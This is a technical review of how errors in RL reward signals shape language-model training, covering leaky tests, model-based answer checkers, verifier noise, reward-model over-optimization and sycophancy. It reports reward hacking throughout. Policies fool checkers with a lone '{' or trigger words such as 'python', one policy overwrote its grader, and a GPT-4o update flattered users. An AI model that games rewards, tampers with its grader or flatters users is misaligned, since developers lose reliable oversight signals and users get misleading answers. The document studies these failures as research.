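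They then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed, and 61% passed. Looser tests always let more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate on the flagged tasks supports the judges' flags, but 61% is an upper bound on the share of patches that were correct, because a wrong patch can pass if its error is in the part that the model stopped testing. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

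OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were one of the main categories of fault, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the label human reviewers chose most often was that the tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. OpenAI says some tests are too strict because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to define what any solution must do. This can also explain the weak tests, since a test written to confirm one fix may not check for the mistakes in another.

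Strict tests can withhold deserved rewards, and training on them can also reward memory of the original project. If a test requires a detail that the task doesn't mention, a policy can earn the reward only by guessing the detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had introduced the required parameter in version 4.1.

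Adding model-written tests isn't a safe way to repair a test suite by itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

### Using a model to compare answers

The usual remedy for false negatives in answer checkers is to use a language model to check whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference. This is a much narrower task than judging an answer from scratch. The model can match 45° to π/4 without a hand-written rule.

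Huang and colleagues used a hybrid that applies the rules first and passes only the answers they reject to the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter comparison model, recall on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%. On the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset, recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3%, but precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepScaleR. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3 with the hybrid and 55.0 with rules alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. These scores come from the best checkpoints of individual runs, so part of this small gap could be chance. But a hybrid with a different comparison model also scored higher than rules alone on Skywork-OR1 (60.6 to 58.7) and in general science (45.0 to 41.4).

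The larger problem is that a model used as a checker can accept nonsense. Checking the rules first doesn't prevent this, because nearly every wrong answer fails the rules and then goes to the model, and the hybrid accepts whatever either part accepts.

Huang and colleagues tried to improve the comparison model by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. This raised its average recall on answers that the rules had rejected from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. While training a policy with it, they had GPT-4o grade a sample of the policy's answers as an estimate of the true reward. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate for about 450 steps. Then the training reward rose sharply while the estimate fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed.

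The policy had learned to answer with a single opening brace, "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case, where the reference was 0.3 and the answer was just the brace, the comparison model's reasoning treated the brace as the set {0.3} and then treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number. The comparison model also failed on the other two datasets. In general science, the policy's best score was 35.9, below the 36.4 it had before training.

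The comparison models are either generative, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict, or discriminative, giving the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues attacked both types on 471 problems with 13 kinds of degenerate answer, including lone symbols, random characters and sentences such as "The answer is correct".

| Comparison model | Type | Recall on answers the rules rejected | Average attack success | Most successful attack |
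|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative | 49% | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Generative | 62% | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | Generative | 86% | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Discriminative | 62% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 78% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Recall is a poor predictor of robustness here. The fine-tuned model and the smaller xVerify recognize the same share of correct answers, but attacks succeed far more often against the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning gives an attacker reasoning to manipulate, and that training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. This is plausible, but both discriminative models come from the same family, so their training data could also explain the difference.

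In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate through step 550. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the original DeepSeek model also showed no visible hacking in its run, even though lone symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time in the attack test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy they trained wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

Larger models aren't reliably safe either. Qwen2.5-72B was fooled by only 1.2% of these attacks on average. But Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which lone symbols and generic openings such as "Thought Process:" fooled the same model 66.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 14.6%. The two studies used different attacks and gave the models different instructions. Huang and colleagues' prompt for models without special training included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, which may account for some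 of the gap. A published robustness score is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform under another prompt.

### Rules, a hybrid or a model

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they have high precision and high recall. Where effective rules don't exist, they recommend combining rules with a model rather than using a model alone, and they prefer a discriminative model to a generative one. In their tests, adding the rules to a comparison model raised its recall on every dataset, partly because small models can overthink simple cases.

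Before adding a model, a designer should check whether the rules' failures are easy to fix. Stripping a trailing full stop takes one line of code, and asking for the angle "in degrees, as a whole number" removes the need to compare 45° with π/4. Such fixes may be enough for competition mathematics, but probably not for general science, where the best of the three rule-based checkers still rejected 42% of correct answers. If the designer does add a model, the code can at least reject any answer without letters or digits before it reaches the model, which would stop the lone brace but not the random characters.

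## How a checker's mistakes change what training produces

Some of a checker's mistakes only slow training, while others teach the policy unwanted behavior. The effect depends mainly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the policy can reproduce, and much less on how many there are.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an output is right. It rewards every right output with the same probability, its recall or true positive rate (TPR), and every wrong output with another, its false positive rate (FPR). If a share $c$ of the policy's outputs on a prompt are right, the average reward is

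$$\bar r = c\,\text{TPR} + (1-c)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + cJ, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. A right output's expected reward is $(1-c)J$ above the average, and a wrong output's is $cJ$ below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be $1-c$ and $c$, so the checker's mistakes multiply both by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

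A checker that accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If half the outputs are right, the average reward is 0.55, so right outputs average 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect checker, both gaps would be 0.5.

GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which the checker's mistakes change. The change is negligible when half the outputs are right. But on a hard prompt, where only 5% are right, the same checker's false positives raise the spread from 0.22 to 0.42. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong outputs then falls from 4.6 to 1.7, which is 36% of its value without mistakes, rather than the 70% expected from $J$ alone.

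Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share $w$ of wrong outputs on a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy produces both right and wrong outputs, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

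- If $J$ is above zero, the wrong share shrinks toward zero.
- If $J$ is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and the policy drifts.
- If $J$ is below zero, the wrong share grows until nearly every output is wrong.

In the model, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker whose $J$ is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The delay gets worse late in training, because any false negatives make the share of wrong answers fall in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$.

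To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
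| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The boundary falls at zero, as the model predicts. The evidence that noise doesn't change the endpoint is weaker, since none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is also surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer responses that ran past the length limit and automatically received no reward, which would have lowered $J$ further.

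The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here, as the spread term predicts. At a success rate of 13%, the gap in advantage between right and wrong outputs is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. With only false negatives, rewards are rare, but every rewarded output is right. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same ordering with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

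The prediction of an unchanged endpoint assumes that the policy already produces some right outputs on each prompt, updates are small, training continues for long enough, and there is no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference policy. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and more training steps won't raise it.

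Even random noise can do more damage than $J$ predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

The most important assumption is that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether the output is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls such errors random. It calls an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the output, for example on whether the output contains a particular word.

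With a random false positive rate of 20%, every kind of wrong output earns the reward one time in five. All mistakes therefore earn the same average reward, which is lower than that of a right answer. Now suppose that a checker is perfect except that it accepts anything containing a certain word, which the policy uses in 1% of its outputs. The false positive rate is about 1% and $J$ is about 0.99, so the checker looks excellent, but any output containing the word earns the reward, whatever the prompt. If the policy learns to always use the word, the false positive rate rises to 100% and $J$ falls to zero, even though the checker hasn't changed. A $J$ measured before training describes the checker only on the outputs that the policy produces at that point.

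Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which code can solve exactly. They added one error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
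| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had such different effects because they came with different ways of answering. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. It improved until nearly every output earned the reward, when the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. With "python", a model wrote Python-like code and then made up the result of running it. Training reinforced this way of answering, even though it made right answers less likely. In one example, the model gave −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637.

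To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues took the outputs that contain a trigger and averaged the advantages they would have received from a perfect checker. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other outputs. They then trained OLMo3-7B on 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

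| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" and "Let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the first destroyed the model's accuracy and the second did no visible harm. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was half as common, and it disappeared as the model learned to give right answers without it. The model of Rad and colleagues may explain the difference. Among behaviors that earn the same reward, the more common ones grow at the expense of the rest, so a rare trigger can lose out to honest answers. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread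 even when they were rare, because the model learned them along with right answers.

The effect also depends on how often the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word was rewarded half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went nearly as well as with a perfect checker. At that rate, a right answer earned twice the trigger's average reward. A 50% rate isn't necessarily safe in other training runs, though. Only about a fifth of the answers were right at the start of training, so the trigger still earned more than an average output, and a policy that found right answers more slowly might have adopted it.

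A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepts near misses so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate, a bias that errors on both sides don't create.

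Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, however, the policy can't avoid the errors, because nothing it does in that subject earns a reward.

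These are artificial errors on one simple task, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. An error's effect depends on what the starting model tends to write. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never produced the word "python", so the error involving that word had no effect on it. The same model did worse than the others with a checker that accepts near misses, and collapsed at most of the tolerances tested.

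Using a perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose the checker accepts 50% of a policy's outputs, and 10% of those are exploits. Then 45% of all outputs are right. If acceptance rises to 60% but exploits grow to 30% of what the checker accepts, only 42% are right. The reward has risen by 10 percentage points while accuracy has fallen by 3.

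Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for exploits to take a growing share of the accepted outputs. They assume that the checker never rejects a right output and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average directions in which to change the weights to make right outputs, exploits and rejected outputs more likely, and let $q$ be the exploits' share of accepted outputs. That share grows when

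$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor right outputs over rejected ones also favor exploits over right outputs. The second is never negative, and it increases with $q$. While an exploit is rare, the first term dominates, so learning the task can suppress the exploit, as it did with "let me verify". Once the exploit is common, its share of the rewards helps make it more common.

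Moya and colleagues also prove that one cannot determine from the ordinary training record whether accepted outputs are exploits, because the outputs, verdicts and gradients would be the same if every accepted output were correct. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate source of information about correctness.

### Training on leaky tests

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, while Zhang studied errors already present in MBPP's original tests. The MBPP errors are systematic, since a wrong program that passes the tests will pass them every time.

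The experiment trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems, using either the original, leaky tests or the extended set as the reward. Each reward had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. Both groups of models were then scored with the extended tests on 292 held-out problems. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, including the rule that the leaky tests would count as harmful only if the models trained on them scored more than 1.5 points worse.

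During training, the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extended tests. On held-out problems, the models trained on the leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the extended tests, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Both groups improved on the starting model. Only about half of the apparent false positives that were rewarded had real bugs, so part of the 8.37-point gap was reward that the extended tests wrongly withheld.

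The policy also did not exploit the leaks more as training went on. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote most of the same wrong programs, which suggests that the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made rather than causing new ones. Unlike "python", each wrong program earns reward on only one problem, so the policy had no single behavior to learn.

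The leaks still had some influence on the updates. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. Zhang found that training with the leaky tests lowered scores by 1.6 points on held-out problems whose own original tests were leaky. But this analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and a second model showed a difference of 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

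The result applies to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short functions and 400 training steps. Five runs per condition are too few to reliably detect a true difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in exploitation, but only one of those tests was sensitive enough to be convincing. A longer run can matter a great deal, since the policy that learned to answer Huang and colleagues' comparison model with a lone brace took about 450 steps to do so.

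A larger model might also find exploits that a small one can't, including ones that work on every problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. The policy ended up hacking in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Zhang's experiment gives no reason to expect that an exploit like that would have a small effect.

### Why some studies find imperfect checkers good enough

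Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, also on MBPP. In their main experiment, they flipped every test verdict in some groups of rollouts. With flips in up to 20% of groups, the average validation score stayed within 1 point of training without flips, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%, where $J$ is zero. The true losses could be larger, because the experiment used only 90 validation problems and a handful of runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

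Training tolerates this kind of error unusually well. Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If 20% of groups are flipped, the other 80% outweigh them, and the average update still points in the right direction at 60% of its usual size. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so no wrong program was consistently rewarded. When they instead flipped 10% of individual rollouts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 for clean training. Individual flips can place a wrong program above a right one in the same group. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

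*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which always give the same answer the same verdict. It also argues that earlier work on training with wrong answer keys looked reassuring because many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. The average score on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, but only on one question, so it is more harmful than a random flip and less dangerous than a trigger that works on every question.

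The studies therefore mostly disagree about which errors to expect, and Plesner and colleagues say their random flips don't model a checker's persistent blind spots. They also tried a more realistic source of error, replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the right test results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They did only one run with each judge and didn't establish whether the policy had found a specific exploit.

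## Reward models trained on comparisons

Most people can read two responses and pick the one they prefer, and a reward model turns these choices into scores. Such choices are often the only usable data for qualities that nobody can write code to recognize, such as a considerate tone, a helpful explanation or a good short story. Asking people to mark each response out of ten doesn't work well, because one rater's 7 may be another's 5.

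### From choices to scores

Developers sample two responses to each prompt, usually from an early version of the policy, and ask a person or an AI system to choose one. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output that produces a single number, the score. To relate scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

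$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' choices more probable. It does this by minimizing a loss, the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 2026).

Suppose two explanations of opportunity cost have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and the rater prefers the first. The gap is 0.8, so the model gave this choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The update raises the first score and lowers the second, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other choice, 0.31. If the rater had preferred the second explanation, the loss would be 1.17 and the update would go the other way with a strength of 0.69, because updates are stronger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

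The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores on different prompts aren't comparable. This doesn't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the average score of each prompt's group of responses, which cancels the constant.

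The choices also don't record why a response was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if the preferred responses are often detailed or polite, the model may learn to reward detail or politeness even on prompts where they don't matter.

Reward models often disagree with raters, even on ordinary responses. The best of the small models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained matched human choices on about 71% of pairs of summaries and 69% of pairs of assistant replies. Newer models are better, but benchmarks have become harder too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on its benchmark than on the predecessor. On most of its questions, the model must pick the one good response out of four. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of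 70.1% on RewardBench 2 for five reward models, including the one that led the benchmark's leaderboard.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark correlate well with downstream performance. But models with the same accuracy can still behave differently in use. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size, varying only the random seeds, and the models had nearly identical accuracy on a given task. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

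### How over-optimization happens

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the comparisons, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Some scores will be too low and others too high, and training moves the policy toward responses whose scores are too high. Past some point, the intended reward falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

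The theorem of Skalse and colleagues can't predict where that point lies, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

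They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the average gold score:

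$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ determines how soon over-optimization cancels it.

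With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. The gain there is 1. With 60,000 samples it falls to 0.66, so the extra sampling makes the chosen responses worse. For reinforcement learning, with made-up values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55, with a gain of about 1.5. The gain falls to zero at $d \approx 20$.

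One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

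Random error alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score 2 above average then has an expected gold score 1 above average, and one with a proxy score 4 above average has an expected gold score 2 above average. Selecting for higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, but only by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

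Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues had already chosen the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it by predicting results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

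Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If training uses $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They derived this from a simplified model and tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$. This held even when simulated rater noise reversed a third of the labels, although for the smallest proxy a line in $\log M$ fit about equally well.

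The rule implies steeply diminishing returns, since 500 times as many comparisons increase $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. It also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses, so the rule still needs testing in real training runs and with human raters.

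### Length and flattery

Early reward models gave higher scores to longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward during training, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream gains from a learned reward.

Developers have since curated their data to remove this bias toward long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school math problems, pairing wrong answers with short and long versions of right answers, which averaged about 170 and 480 words. An older model ranked the right answer first more often when it was long. Several newer models ranked it first less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. The models also favored confident wording, and starting a right answer with "I'm not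 entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Flattery, or sycophancy, is harder to remove than the length and confidence biases. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers could reduce the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations, but the same method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

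Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. If the policy maximizes its score $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original policy, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose a reply that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. Under Bradley–Terry, the agreeing reply scores $\log 1.5$ higher, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. If the original policy agreed 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 36% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 94% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

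Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the analysis predicts. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement with false beliefs from the reward, but this needs a detector for agreement, which the policy could learn to exploit.

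### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users give these ratings to single responses rather than comparing responses, but the ratings also measure what people like. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

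The evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If flattery earns approval in training, it will probably earn approval in the trial, so a good result could come from either a better model or a more flattering one. The testers' impressions were closer to an independent measure.

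By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in use. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

### KL penalties and extreme scores

The most common protection is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A developer still needs another measure, such as new human ratings, to find the peak, because the proxy score doesn't show it.

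The penalty can also fail outright if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this happens depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. In a heavy tail, the probability of larger errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that a response scores at least $x$ is $1/x^2$, which is a heavy tail, and that scores of 1,000 or more are always errors. If a policy produced responses scoring 1,000 once in every hundred attempts and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.08. If it instead produced responses scoring a million once in every 100,000 attempts, its average would rise by the same amount with a KL divergence of less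 than 0.0002. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy barely changes and gets no better at the task. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-x}$, either strategy would require a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. The two open reward models they tested looked consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest scores on extremely improbable strings. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 for a KL divergence of 13.

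This is reassuring about extreme scores, but independence probably doesn't hold in practice. The failures that Gao and colleagues measured also don't require heavy tails, and the proof shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Capping the score prevents unlimited rewards. GRPO has a similar effect, because in a group of eight no rollout's advantage can exceed 2.47, however extreme its score.

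### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Another approach is to average several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If five models have independent errors of equal size, averaging them cuts the typical error by more than half. But if all five overvalue length, their average does too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the ideal one if the models' errors average out, but any bias they share remains.

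Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But all the members shared some errors, and training exploited them. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of language models judging math solutions made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

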